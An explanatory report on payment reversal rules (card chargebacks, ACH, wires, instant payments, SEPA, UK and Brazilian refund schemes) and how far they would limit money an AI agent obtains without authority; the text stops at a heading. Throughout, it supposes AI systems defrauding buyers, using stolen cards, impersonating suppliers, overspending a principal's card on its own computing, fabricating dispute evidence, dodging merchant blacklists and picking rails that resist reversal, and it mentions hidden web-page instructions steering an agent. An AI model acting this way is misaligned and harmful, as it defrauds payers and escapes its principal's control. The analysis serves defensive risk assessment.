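# Payment reversal, chargebacks and settlement finality as limits on money obtained by AI agents

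## How payments are reversed, and when they become final

A payment reversal returns money to the payer after a payment has gone through. Card networks and banks offer reversals mainly to protect customers against fraud, billing mistakes and sellers who never deliver, and a customer can often ask for one weeks or months after paying. Blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many independent computers, mostly have no such procedure. Once the computers have accepted a bitcoin transfer, no bank or company can reverse it. Stablecoins are blockchain tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. They fall in between because some issuers can stop a token from moving.

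The difference between reversible and final payments now matters for AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks on their own toward a goal set by a person. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a growing set of products that let agents spend through card networks, bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent with such access may be able to receive money as well as spend it, including money that nobody gave it permission to have. Where payers can reverse their payments for months, the agent could apparently lose that money long after receiving it. A payment rail is any system that moves money between parties, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. This raises the questions of whether money that an AI system obtains through reversible rails does stay recoverable for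 months, and whether the demand for final settlement in agent commerce, where some sellers want payments that no one can undo, weakens that protection.

### A card purchase from start to finish

Suppose Alice buys headphones for $100 from an online shop. She is the payer and the shop is the payee. The bank that gave Alice her card is the issuer, and the bank or processor that receives card payments for the shop is the acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two and sets the rules they follow. One company can fill several of these roles, as the news site Silicon Canals notes. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes how the chain works, based on what Mastercard officials told Federal Reserve analysts. *Let's speak the same language* (van Hee, Kosse and colleagues, 2025) gives the same basic sequence.

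The first step is authorization. The shop sends Alice's card details through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which checks that the card is valid, the account is open and she has enough money or credit. Mastercard put its average network response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. No money has moved at this point, and the approval does not show that Alice is the buyer. Chase's *Merchant Services Basics* warns merchants that an authorized payment can still be disputed.

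Clearing is the exchange of records. The shop stores its approved sales and sends them to the acquirer in a batch, usually at least once a day. The acquirer passes them to the network, which sorts them by issuer, gives each issuer the details it needs to bill its cardholders, and calculates how much each bank owes or is owed.

Settlement is the movement of money between the banks. Mastercard adds up each bank's debits and credits for the day and moves one net sum, so Alice's $100 is not sent separately. The acquirer then pays the shop on a schedule set by their contract. In 2013 most merchants had their money within 24 hours of submitting their sales for settlement, and *How CAS Works*, the U.S. Treasury's description of the card service for federal agencies, also lists next-day funds. An acquirer that has doubts about a merchant can insist on a contract with a longer payout delay.

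Suppose the headphones never arrive and the shop ignores Alice's messages. She can ask her issuer for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment through the issuer and the network. Time limits apply, and her complaint must fit an accepted ground. The grounds Herbst-Murphy lists include a double charge, faulty or misdescribed goods, goods that never arrived, and a subscription that kept billing after the customer cancelled. The issuer submits the dispute to the network, which routes it to the acquirer, and the shop may be able to contest it. If Alice wins, the network subtracts $100 from the acquirer's net settlement and adds it to the issuer's. The acquirer must then collect the money from the shop. If the shop has closed or cannot pay, the acquirer bears the loss.

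This last rule explains much of the system's design. Mastercard told the analysts that it prefers to have a regulated bank stand behind each merchant because retailers have historically held less capital than banks and faced less supervision. Few purchases end in a dispute, but the processor TSYS estimated chargebacks at half of one percent of US card volume in 2008, or about $15 billion.

### Bank transfers and stablecoin transfers

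Van Hee and colleagues describe every payment as a movement within or between "closed systems", each with one issuer whose funds stay inside it. If Alice pays Bob $100 and they use the same bank, the bank makes two entries on its books, subtracting $100 from her account and adding $100 to his. If they use different banks, the payment takes three moves: from Alice to her bank, from her bank to Bob's bank through the accounts both banks hold at the central bank, and from Bob's bank to Bob. A card payment follows much the same route, with the card network calculating the net amounts between the banks.

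A plain bank transfer lacks the card network's dispute procedure. Alice's bank can ask Bob's bank to send the money back, but whether Bob's bank does so depends on the rules of the transfer scheme, often on whether Bob agrees, and on whether the money is still in his account.

When Alice sends Bob $100 in stablecoins from the same issuer, the tokens move from her address to his in one step. Banks are involved only when someone buys tokens with ordinary money or cashes them in, so the transfer has no acquirer to debit and no recipient's bank to ask for the money back. On a public blockchain, independent computers record the transfers, but the stablecoin issuer controls the token's program and may be able to use it to freeze or confiscate tokens. Van Hee and colleagues leave out this separation to keep their model simple, and assume that whoever issues the funds also runs the system that transfers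 them.

Marino and Juels write that control is also possible at exchanges, where people swap tokens for ordinary currency, and at custodial wallets, where a company keeps the customer's keys. They expect a capable agent to find ways around these controls, for instance by choosing exchanges that barely check customers' identities.

Payments also differ in who starts them. In a push payment, such as a bank transfer or an ordinary stablecoin transfer, the payer instructs a bank or wallet to send money. In a pull payment, such as a direct debit, the payee collects money from the payer's account. Card payments are also pull payments, though less obviously. Runa's *How Payout Platforms Handle Push and Pull Payments* explains that the customer only presents the card, and the business starts the collection.

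PXP's *Push Payments* lists dispute rights and liability among the things that depend on whether a payment is pushed or pulled. This is because a payee that pulls money is making a claim on someone else's account, which the payer's bank can ask it to justify. With a push, the bank has followed its own customer's instruction.

A thief who has card details can start a pull payment without the payer's knowledge, but a push payment requires either control of the payer's account or the payer's cooperation. Getting that cooperation by deceit is known as authorized push payment fraud. The payment company Checkout.com acknowledges in *Push payments vs pull payments* that recovering the money is often harder in these cases because the payer started the transaction.

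### Refunds, chargebacks, recalls, freezes and court orders

In everyday speech, "reversal" can mean any of several acts, which differ in who can start them and where the money ends up.

| Act | Who starts it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The payee, by choice | The payee pays the payer back |
| Chargeback | The issuer, after the payer disputes a card payment | The network debits the acquirer and credits the issuer; the acquirer then tries to collect from the payee |
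| Recall | The payer's bank, by a request to the payee's bank | The payee's bank returns the transfer if the rules, the payee or the remaining balance allow it |
| Freeze | A bank, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer | The funds stop moving, and nobody receives them |
| Court-ordered return | A judge, on a claim by the payer or the state | The holder, or a firm that keeps the holder's funds, must hand them over |

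A refund is of little use against a thief because it depends on the recipient's goodwill. A court order comes from outside the payment rail, so it can reach money that the rail treats as final, but the court needs a person or institution to direct the order to. Marino and Juels worry that if an agent operates under a pseudonym or runs on a decentralized network of machines, its victims may find nobody to sue and no institution able to seize the funds.

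### Legal and technical finality

Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can undo a payment under the rules of its rail. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, the payments committee at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer, or the discharge of an obligation, and adds that it is a legally defined moment. In a provisional transfer, by contrast, some party keeps a right, by law or by agreement, to take the payment back.

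Technical finality concerns the state of a ledger. BIS's *Application of the PFMI to stablecoin arrangements*, which applies international payment-system standards to stablecoins, uses "technical settlement" to mean the point when the ledger shows that a transaction has occurred. On some blockchains, the network may still drop a recorded transfer. The chance of this shrinks as the network adds more transactions, but never reaches zero. A fork, in which the ledger splits into competing versions, can also erase transfers that looked complete.

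Legal and technical finality can therefore differ. A transfer may be legally final but no longer appear in the surviving version of the ledger. It may also look settled on a forked ledger while someone with a valid claim asks a court to revoke it. Under the guidance, important stablecoin systems should define when a transfer becomes final and prevent such mismatches. BIS warns that if no legal entity is responsible for the transfer system, there may be no way to enforce the legal position against the ledger.

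Even in ordinary payment systems, it is not always clear when a payment becomes final. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects transfer orders that have entered a designated system from being undone by a participant's insolvency. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would replace the directive, acknowledges that member states differ on when an order becomes irrevocable, and that the directive assumes account-based systems and leaves the position of distributed ledgers uncertain. Such laws are meant to keep one failure from spreading to other banks, not to settle whether the recipient had a right to the payment.

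The same is true of card payments. The banks' settlement of Alice's $100 can be final within a day, but she can still dispute the purchase long afterwards, because a chargeback adds a new entry in the opposite direction and leaves the original settlement in place. Under the card network's rules, the shop can lose the money until her right to dispute expires.

### Payer refund and recovery from the holder

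In a payer refund, the payer gets the money back, whoever bears the cost. In a recovery from the holder, someone takes the money back from the party that obtained it. A successful chargeback always leads to a payer refund, but it may not lead to a recovery.

Suppose the headphone shop was a fraud from the start and charged 50 customers $100 each, or $5,000 in all. By the time the disputes arrive, the acquirer has paid the shop $4,000, which the owner has moved elsewhere, and still holds $1,000. All 50 customers win their disputes and get their $5,000 back, but the owner loses only $1,000 and the acquirer loses the other $4,000. More generally, if customers get back an amount *R* and the acquirer can still reach an amount *H* of the seller's money, the amount recovered from the seller is the smaller of *R* and *H*, and someone else covers any remainder.

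Herbst-Murphy's list of risks to the card system includes merchant collusion and "bust-out" fraud, in which the culprits run up transactions and then disappear. She cites a 2013 case in which US authorities accused 18 people of a $200 million fraud that used sham merchants and fake identities. That figure does not show how much any bank later recovered.

A freeze can stop the holder from using the money while the payer is still waiting to get it back. It may therefore limit an AI system's spending more than a full refund at the acquirer's expense, which repays the payer but leaves the money with the holder.

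Refunds that an acquirer pays when the merchant cannot still have an indirect effect, since they give acquirers good reason to check merchants before accepting them and to hold back part of their receipts. How much protection this gives depends on whether the acquirer checks the merchant and withholds the money before the payout.

### Four ways an AI system could obtain money without authority

The person who can seek a reversal depends on how the AI system came by the money.

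1. It could sell under false pretences, taking payment for goods or services that it never means to deliver. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that, told to grow its cryptocurrency holdings, launches a pyramid scheme on a blockchain. The defrauded buyer or investor would have standing to seek reversal.

2. It could use stolen payment details, either to charge cards through a merchant account that it controls or to buy things from honest sellers. The cardholder or account holder whose details it used would have standing. When the seller is honest, however, a chargeback may fall on that seller and leave the AI system with whatever it bought, for example computing time that it has already consumed.

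3. It could persuade someone to send money, by impersonating a relative or a supplier, say. The sender would have standing to ask for the money back, though with a weaker claim under many rules because the sender approved the payment.

4. It could misuse the account of its principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. The principal would have standing as the account holder, but would first have to deal with the awkward fact of having given the agent access.

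An agent might also earn money by doing real work that its principal never allowed. Its customers would have received what they paid for and have no honest grounds for a dispute, so payment reversal would do little to limit this income.

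## Card and bank payments: who can reverse them, and for how long

Whether a payer can get money back depends heavily on the payment method. Someone who pays with a Visa or Mastercard card usually has 120 days to dispute the charge, and occasionally almost 18 months. A US consumer's bank has 60 days to return an unauthorized debit, while a US company's bank has about two banking days. A wire or instant transfer usually becomes final once the recipient's bank accepts it, which may be seconds after the payer sends it.

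### A card dispute, stage by stage

Suppose again that Alice's $100 headphones never arrive. When her dispute reaches the shop, the shop can either pay or send back evidence, as Visa's *Merchant Dispute Resolution Best Practices* (2019) explains. Each stage of the dispute has its own conditions and deadline, which Visa's rulebook for its member banks (2024) gives in detail.

Alice must first try to settle the matter with the shop. If the shop gave no delivery date, her issuer must also wait 15 days after the purchase before filing, unless waiting would make it miss the final deadline. The issuer must check that her complaint fits one of Visa's grounds for a dispute, and it can dispute each purchase only once, with one narrow exception.

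If Alice used a credit card, US law lets her withhold the disputed $100 while the bank investigates, and many issuers post a temporary credit anyway. If she used a debit card and disputes the charge as unauthorized, her bank must give her a provisional credit when it needs more than ten business days to investigate. The bank can take this credit back if it rejects her claim.

When the issuer files a $100 dispute over undelivered goods, another consumer complaint or a processing error, the $100 moves immediately between the two banks, from the acquirer to the issuer. The acquirer then has 30 days to answer on the shop's behalf, and gets the $100 back when it does. If the issuer wants to continue, it has 30 days to make what Visa calls a pre-arbitration attempt, for example by sending new documents. The acquirer has another 30 days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, the issuer has ten days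 to ask Visa to arbitrate.

Disputes over fraud and authorization are shorter and favor the issuer. As before, filing the dispute moves the money to the issuer, but the acquirer cannot get it back just by responding and must make the pre-arbitration attempt itself within 30 days. The issuer then has 30 days to respond, after which the acquirer has ten days to take the case to arbitration. In both kinds of dispute, either bank can appeal Visa's ruling, according to ServiceNow's *About pre-arbitration and arbitration* (2026), a guide to dispute-handling software for banks.

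If an issuer files on day 120 after the purchase and every party uses all the time allowed, a consumer dispute reaches arbitration on day 220 and a fraud dispute on day 190. Cases against a seller that has disappeared should end much sooner. An acquirer that can't get evidence from its seller has little basis for contesting the dispute, so it will often lose about a month after the filing. Under Visa's rules, a bank that misses a deadline becomes responsible for the disputed amount, and Visa moves the money itself if the bank fails to pay.

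Sellers have less time than their acquirers because the processor uses some of the 30 days itself. Adyen, a payment processor, gives sellers 18 days to answer a Visa chargeback, but in July 2025 it cut this to nine days for payments processed locally in the United States and Canada. Its sellers have 40 days for Mastercard and 14 for American Express. For American Express chargebacks, Adyen charges the disputed amount to the seller first and returns it only if the seller's defense succeeds.

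When an issuer requests a chargeback, Mastercard adds a step before the formal procedure. It connects the merchant and the cardholder and gives them 72 hours to resolve the problem, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*. If the merchant does not respond, the formal procedure begins.

The seller's evidence consists mostly of its own records. If a cardholder denies buying a download, for instance, Visa lets the acquirer submit a description of the file and the time of the download, along with at least two further items such as the buyer's internet address, device number or account details. A dishonest seller could invent such records, and an AI system could do so with little effort for many disputes at once. Visa's rules offer some protection, since an issuer can refuse the evidence after contacting the cardholder and explaining why the dispute continues,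 but this depends on the cardholder replying.

### Card time limits and their exceptions

ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024) lists 24 grounds for a Visa dispute, 20 of which have a time limit of 120 days. The other four have a limit of 75 days and concern technical faults, such as a sale that the shop processed after the issuer had declined it. The 120-day limit listed for "late presentment", where the acquirer submits a sale too late, appears to be out of date, because Visa moved this ground into its authorization group and cut the limit to 75 days in April 2024.

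For fraud, the 120 days run from the date the purchase was processed. For undelivered goods, they can run instead from the last date the buyer expected delivery, but never beyond 540 days from processing. If Visa processes Alice's purchase on March 1 and the shop promises delivery by June 1, her issuer can file until September 29. The 540-day cap would shorten her time only if the promised delivery were more than 420 days after processing.

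A fraudulent seller therefore has some control over how long its sales stay open to dispute. Buyers have about four months to dispute a charge for downloads that were promised immediately and never sent, but 485 days if they ordered a gadget due in a year. An AI system trying to keep the money from card sales would do better with the downloads, although advance orders might bring in more money before anyone complained.

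Misrepresentation disputes have similar time limits. The issuer can file within 120 days of processing or the date the buyer received the goods or services. If the buyer negotiated with the seller during that time, the issuer may instead have 60 days from the buyer's first complaint to the bank. The same 540-day cap applies. Visa's examples include investment sellers that refuse to let customers withdraw their balances, and firms that charge a fee to recover lost money and then do nothing. In such cases, the buyer may have to produce an account record showing the balance and the attempted withdrawal. Since scammers often lock victims out, Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021) allows other proof, such as an email or a screenshot showing the account is inaccessible.

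Under the 2021 notice, if a merchant goes bankrupt before delivering, the 120 days still run from the expected delivery date, up to the 540-day cap. Visa made an exception for gift cards with no expiration date that one business sells for another. For example, a shopper who buys such a card for a spa at a grocery store has only 120 days from the purchase if the spa later goes bankrupt, because the grocery store has already done what it was paid to do.

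Mastercard's limits are close to Visa's. *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit*, by Chargebacks911, a company that sells dispute services, gives 90 days for most authorization and point-of-interaction errors and 120 days for most fraud and cardholder disputes. Adyen lists a single Mastercard limit of 120 days but says that some Visa and Mastercard disputes can arrive up to 540 days after the purchase. Both sources simplify Mastercard's rules, so 90 days is the safer figure for a technical error. Adyen also lists 180 days for China's UnionPay and 75 to 120 days for STAR, a US debit network.

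The Visa figures come from the April 2024 edition of its rules. Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a holiday-season guide for online shops, still gives the same limits of 120 days, 540 days, 30 days for each response and 10 days for arbitration.

These rights don't cover some card payments, even when a thief made them. Visa generally bars a fraud dispute if the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity through Visa Secure, an online check that may ask for a passcode. It also bars one if the issuer has already filed more than 35 disputes on the same account in the past 120 days, which could matter if an AI system made many small charges on one stolen card. Visa allows no fraud disputes over mobile push payments, which the buyer starts from a phone.

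Cardholders have had narrower dispute rights for cryptocurrency purchases since October 2024. If Alice buys bitcoin with her card and a con artist then persuades her to send it on, her issuer cannot dispute the purchase as fraud. The issuer can claim non-delivery only if the bitcoin never reached the wallet address she gave, and the seller can answer that claim with the blockchain record of the transfer. The card network thus treats the purchase as complete when the bitcoin arrives, and recovering it after a later theft depends on tracing it.

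### What US law adds to the networks' rules

The networks' time limits are terms of contracts between banks. Cardholders in the United States also have legal rights against their own bank, whether or not the bank can pass the cost to the seller's side.

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 and Regulation Z, which implements it, give credit card holders these rights. Alice can dispute an unauthorized charge, a wrong amount or goods that never arrived by writing to her bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The bank must acknowledge her notice within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Federal law also limits her liability for unauthorized use to $50.

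Another provision lets a cardholder raise complaints about quality or non-delivery against the bank, just as she could against the seller. It normally covers purchases over $50 made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. She must have tried in good faith to settle with the seller, and she can dispute only the part of the charge that she has not yet paid off. The distance rule dates from before online shopping, so network chargebacks are usually simpler for someone who bought from a distant website.

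The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and other electronic payments from consumer accounts. The consumer has 60 days from the statement to report an unauthorized payment. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 calendar days if it gives provisional credit. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit-card purchases, new accounts and payments started abroad. A consumer who loses a card and reports it within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50. Reporting later can raise this to $500, and a consumer who misses the 60-day deadline can lose everything a thief takes after it.

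Regulation E covers unauthorized and incorrect payments but not goods that fail to arrive, so if Alice bought her headphones with a debit card, the network's rules are her main protection against non-delivery. A payment counts as unauthorized if it was made by someone who tricked the consumer into handing over access to the account, but normally not if the consumer sent it after a con artist lied about what it was for. Whether a payment by the consumer's own AI agent can count as unauthorized is a separate question.

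Businesses have fewer of these rights. Regulation E applies only to consumer accounts, and Regulation Z's procedure for billing errors applies only to consumer credit. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorized card use also covers business cards, but a company that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree to other terms with its bank. If an AI system took money from companies, they would therefore depend mainly on network rules, their contracts and how quickly their accountants noticed.

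### Who bears the loss on a card payment

An acquirer that has lost a chargeback usually has several ways under its contract to collect the money from the seller. The simplest is to deduct the amount from sales it has not yet paid out. If those sales don't cover it, the acquirer can use any reserve it has kept, and then try to debit the seller's bank account. After that it has to send a bill, call on a personal guarantee if the owner gave one, or sue. How much of the seller's money the acquirer still holds when it loses the chargeback depends on its payout delay and reserves.

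Many small sellers take payments through a platform or payment facilitator, a company that signs up sellers under its own agreement with an acquirer. When a payment is reversed, the acquirer debits the facilitator, which then has to collect from the seller.

If the seller's balance with the processor is empty but the business is still trading, the chargeback makes the balance negative and later sales repay the shortfall. Recovery is harder if the business has closed, because the bank will reject a debit from a closed account and the acquirer cannot simply debit other accounts the owner holds elsewhere. The acquirer becomes one creditor among others, and may have to identify the owner before it can sue.

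Visa requires an acquirer that ends a merchant's contract for cause to list the merchant in a screening database that acquirers share, by the end of the next business day after it sends notice. This makes it harder for the same owner to open another merchant account, but an AI system could get around the list if it obtained new identities or recruited people to apply on its behalf.

The loss from a valid dispute falls first on the seller, then on any payment facilitator, and then on the acquirer. The network guarantees settlement between its members, so it covers the loss if the acquirer cannot pay, but a single fraudulent shop would rarely cause losses large enough to require this.

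When the network's rules bar a dispute, the loss falls on the issuer or the cardholder. Suppose a thief gets past an identity check and spends $100 on Alice's credit card at an honest shop. The law limits Alice's liability to $50, and most issuers waive that too. Her issuer cannot pass the cost on as a fraud dispute, so it pays. If neither the network's rules nor the law protects the cardholder, as when she waits too long to complain about missing goods, she bears the loss herself.

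In this example, neither the shop nor the thief loses anything. The issuer's refund gives Alice the same $100 that a chargeback would, but no bank tries to debit the thief.

### US bank debits and credits through ACH

The automated clearing house, or ACH, is the US network for bank payments sent in batches, such as wages, rent and utility bills. It carries both pull payments, called debits, such as a gym collecting a monthly fee, and push payments, called credits, such as an employer paying wages. Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, treats debits and credits very differently when a payment goes wrong.

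The payee's bank guarantees that the payer authorized a debit. Suppose a fraudulent company debits $2,000 from Bob's personal account. If Bob signs a statement that he never agreed to this, his bank can return the debit within 60 days of settlement. The return takes $2,000 from the company's bank, which then tries to debit the company's account. If the account is empty, the company's bank bears the loss, much as an acquirer does when a card seller can't pay.

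Bob can have a little longer to report the debit under Regulation E than his bank has to return it under Nacha's rules. His 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, which may be a month after the debit. He could complain 85 days after the debit and still be entitled to a refund, although his bank can no longer use the ordinary return. The bank then has to claim that the fraudster's bank broke its guarantee. Nacha generally allows such claims for two years on consumer accounts and one year on business accounts, but they take more effort because the banks handle them outside the automatic return process.

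If the $2,000 came from a company's account, the ordinary return period is two banking days. A company that checks its account once a week could easily miss that deadline. Many companies therefore ask their banks to block all debits except those from approved payees, which is a better defense than trying to reverse the payment later.

Nacha also monitors how often banks return a company's debits. If they return more than 0.5 percent as unauthorized, Nacha can open an inquiry, and the company's bank may have to bring the rate down or stop processing the company's debits. This gives that bank a reason to act before losses grow, but a scheme that pulls money for only a few days could be over before the returns arrive.

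An ACH credit is harder to undo because the payer sent it. The payer or its bank can reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong recipient within five banking days, but the recipient's bank can send the reversal back if the account lacks the money. For other problems, including fraud, the payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Rule changes that Nacha phased in during 2024 and 2025 allow this request for any reason and require the recipient's bank to reply within ten banking days, though it can refuse.

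### US wires and instant payments

A wire transfer moves a single, usually large, payment between banks. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, sets most of the rules. The sender can cancel a payment order before a bank accepts it, provided the bank has a reasonable chance to act on the cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the sender can cancel only if that bank agrees or a rule of the wire system allows it, and only if the order was unauthorized or resulted from certain mistakes, such as a duplicate payment, an excessive amount or the wrong recipient.

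Suppose an AI system poses as a supplier and persuades a company's accounts clerk to wire $50,000 to a new account. The clerk had authority to send the wire and sent it to the account he intended. The company's bank can ask the recipient's bank for help, but being lied to doesn't give the company a general right to reverse the payment. The company can ask a court to freeze the account, or sue the recipient if it can find them.

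If the AI system instead broke into the company's online banking and sent the wire itself, Article 4A by default requires the company's bank to refund the unauthorized payment. But if the bank and the company had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company will usually bear the loss unless it can show that the thief did not get access through the company's staff or systems. A company that wants a refund has at most one year from the bank's notice of the payment to object, and may lose interest on the money if it waits more than 90 days.

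In this case, the company's bank pays the refund regardless of what happens to the recipient. The $50,000 may still be in the thief's account, or it may have left within minutes.

Regulation E excludes transfers through Fedwire (the Federal Reserve's wire system) and similar systems, so banks have generally treated consumer wires as outside its protection. In a lawsuit against Citibank, New York's attorney general argued that the regulation does cover part of a wire that a consumer starts online.

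Instant payments make everyday transfers as final as wires. RTP, launched in 2017 by a company owned by large banks, and FedNow, launched in 2023 by the Federal Reserve, both run at all hours and make money available within seconds. Both carry only push payments, which the sender initiates. Once the recipient's bank accepts a payment, the sender cannot revoke it. The sender's bank can request a return, but the recipient's bank may refuse, and may be unable to comply if the recipient has moved the money. This finality also applies to large sums, since RTP raised its limit to $10 million per payment in 2025.

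If a thief sends an instant payment from a consumer's account, Regulation E still requires her bank to refund her if she reports it in time, even though the bank cannot recall the payment. The payment can therefore remain final for the recipient while the payer's bank bears the loss.

### Direct debits and transfers in Europe

SEPA Core, the main direct debit scheme under the Single Euro Payments Area's common rules for euro bank payments, gives consumers some of the strongest reversal rights of any payment method. A payer can claim a refund of a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. If the payer never authorized the debit, the period is 13 months. The payer's bank takes the refund back from the payee's bank, which then debits the payee and bears the loss if the payee cannot pay. A separate scheme for payments between businesses has no eight-week refund for authorized debits.

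SEPA credit transfers have no such general right. If a bank sends the same transfer twice or makes a technical error, it has ten banking days to ask for the money back. If the transfer was fraudulent, it has up to 13 months. The payee's bank must respond, but it usually needs the payee's consent to debit the account, and a thief is unlikely to consent. SEPA instant transfers use a similar recall procedure, but the money arrives in about ten seconds and the payee can send it elsewhere just as fast.

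European law also requires the payer's bank to refund unauthorized payments. The payer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. As in the United States, this protects payers much better when a thief takes over their account than when a thief talks them into sending money.

### Refunds for deceived payers in the UK and Brazil

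Britain and Brazil both have special rules for people tricked into sending an instant payment, but the money to repay them comes from different sources.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment fraud. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and charities that send money within the UK by Faster Payments, an instant payment system, or CHAPS, a system for large transfers. A victim must claim within 13 months of the last payment. The payer's bank must normally refund up to £85,000 within five business days, though it can pause that period to gather information and can deduct up to £100. It can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, but it cannot use negligence against a vulnerable customer.

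The payee's bank then repays half of the refund to the payer's bank. Both banks pay their share even if the money is never found. If Carol sends £10,000 to a fake investment firm, she can get up to £10,000 back from the banks, but the refund takes nothing from the firm. The payee's bank may freeze whatever is left in the firm's account, and it has good reason to look because it bears half the loss.

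The UK rules apply only when the money goes to an account that the victim does not control. A scammer can avoid them by telling Carol to send the £10,000 to her own account at a crypto exchange, buy tokens there and then send the tokens on. The scheme does not reimburse the bank payment because it goes to Carol herself, and the theft happens later, in the token transfer.

Since 2021, Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has had a procedure for recovering money from the recipient's account. The payer can report fraud, a scam or coercion to their bank within 80 days of the payment. The recipient's bank blocks the money available in the account while the two banks investigate, which may take up to seven days. If they confirm the fraud, the money goes back to the payer. If the account holds only part of it, the bank can monitor the account for up to 90 days and return more money as it arrives.

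This procedure originally reached only the account that received the payment, so thieves immediately moved the money on, often through several accounts they had rented or opened with false documents. Since February 2026, the Central Bank of Brazil has required all Pix institutions to trace the money's likely path into later accounts, where banks can also block and return it. When the search succeeds, the central bank expects the money to be returned within 11 days of the report.

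A chargeback, an ACH return and a SEPA refund reach only the first account that received the payment. The extension lets Pix recover money from later accounts too, although the procedure does not cover commercial disputes or take money from recipients who acted in good faith. If an AI system used stolen Pix money to buy computing time from an honest cloud company, the company should therefore keep the payment. The procedure also cannot recover money that the thief has withdrawn as cash or converted to crypto outside the system. Because it can recover only what remains in the accounts, a Brazilian victim may get nothing where a British one would get a full refund.

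### The rails compared

The table shows the usual rules for each payment rail. "Payee debited" means the reversal procedure includes an attempt to take money from the account that received the payment.

| Rail | Who can seek reversal, and why | Until when | Who pays | Payee debited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | Cardholder, through the issuer, for fraud, non-delivery, misdescription or errors | Usually 120 days; 75 or 90 for some technical errors; up to 540 for some late deliveries | Seller, then facilitator or acquirer; issuer or cardholder if the rules bar a dispute | Yes, through the acquirer |
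| ACH debit, US consumer | Account holder, for an unauthorized debit | 60 days from settlement | Payee, then payee's bank | Yes |
| ACH debit, US business | Account holder, for an unauthorized debit | Two banking days | Payee, then payee's bank; often the payer after the deadline | Yes, if the return is in time |
| ACH credit | Payer's side, for a duplicate or certain other errors | Five banking days; later only by request | Payee if the money remains; otherwise usually the payer | Only if the money is there |
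| US wire | Payer, for an unauthorized order or certain mistakes | Before acceptance; afterwards only with the recipient bank's agreement or under a system rule | Payer's bank for some unauthorized orders; otherwise the payer | Rarely |
| RTP and FedNow | Payer's bank, by request; consumers can claim a refund for unauthorized payments | No right to revoke after acceptance; consumer refund claims within 60 days of the statement | Payer's bank for unauthorized consumer payments; otherwise usually the payer | Only if the recipient's side agrees |
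| SEPA Core direct debit | Payer, for any reason or for lack of authorization | Eight weeks; 13 months if unauthorized | Payee, then payee's bank | Yes |
| SEPA credit transfer | Payer's bank, for duplicates, technical errors or fraud | Ten banking days; 13 months for fraud | Payer's bank if unauthorized; otherwise the payee if it consents, or the payer | Usually only with consent |
| UK Faster Payments and CHAPS | Deceived consumers, very small businesses and charities | 13 months from the last payment | The two banks, half each, up to £85,000 | No, unless the bank separately freezes the money |
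| Pix | Payer, for fraud, scams or coercion | 80 days | Recipient and, since 2026, later holders, up to the balances found | Yes |

How safe a bank payment is in the recipient's hands therefore depends on the type of payment and on whether the payer is a consumer or a company. Suppose an AI system obtains $10,000 from a US payer and leaves it in the receiving account. If it pulled the money from a consumer by ACH debit, the consumer's bank could take it back for 60 days. If it pulled the money from a company the same way, the risk of reversal would largely end after two banking days. If it persuaded either payer to send an instant payment, no one could simply reverse it even on the first day, although the recipient's bank could still freeze the account if it suspected fraud.

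## Whether a payment made by an AI agent can be disputed

US payers have the strongest refund rights for payments they did not authorize. Payers whose AI agent misspends money often cannot use these rights, because the law generally treats a payment as authorized if the payer gave the agent the means to make it, even if the agent then ignored the payer's instructions.

Suppose Dana asks an AI agent to buy office supplies for up to $300. The agent instead spends $2,000 renting a cloud company's servers to run programs of its own. The cloud company is honest and knows nothing about Dana's instructions. Her chance of getting the $2,000 back depends on how the agent paid. Regulation E covers a debit card payment from her personal account, Regulation Z covers a credit card payment, and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers a bank transfer from a business account.

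### If the agent used a debit card

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Dana's payment seems to meet these conditions, since she never agreed to buy cloud computing and gained nothing from it, but the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the bureau's official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" if, for example, a relative or coworker exceeds the authority she gave them.

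The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so an AI agent is not one. This probably doesn't help Dana. Her bank could argue that she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent made it with card details she had supplied. Under either argument, the payment would not count as unauthorized.

Dana could limit her loss by quickly telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission to make payments. If the agent spent $500 a day for four days and she told the bank after the second payment, she would bear the first $1,000, and the bank would have to treat the other $1,000 as unauthorized.

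Dana would have a better claim if she had never given the agent her card. Regulation E's protection for consumers tricked into sharing a login also applies when a hacker steals the login from another company, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. Carelessness does not reduce these rights, and the bank cannot make her waive them. If Dana had asked the agent only to sort her email, and it had found and used her card number there, she could argue that the same reasoning applies.

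The outcome is less clear if a fraudster manipulates an agent that does have the card, for instance by hiding instructions on a web page. Dana could say that the fraudster caused the payment, while the bank could reply that the agent she had trusted with her card made it.

### If the agent used a credit card

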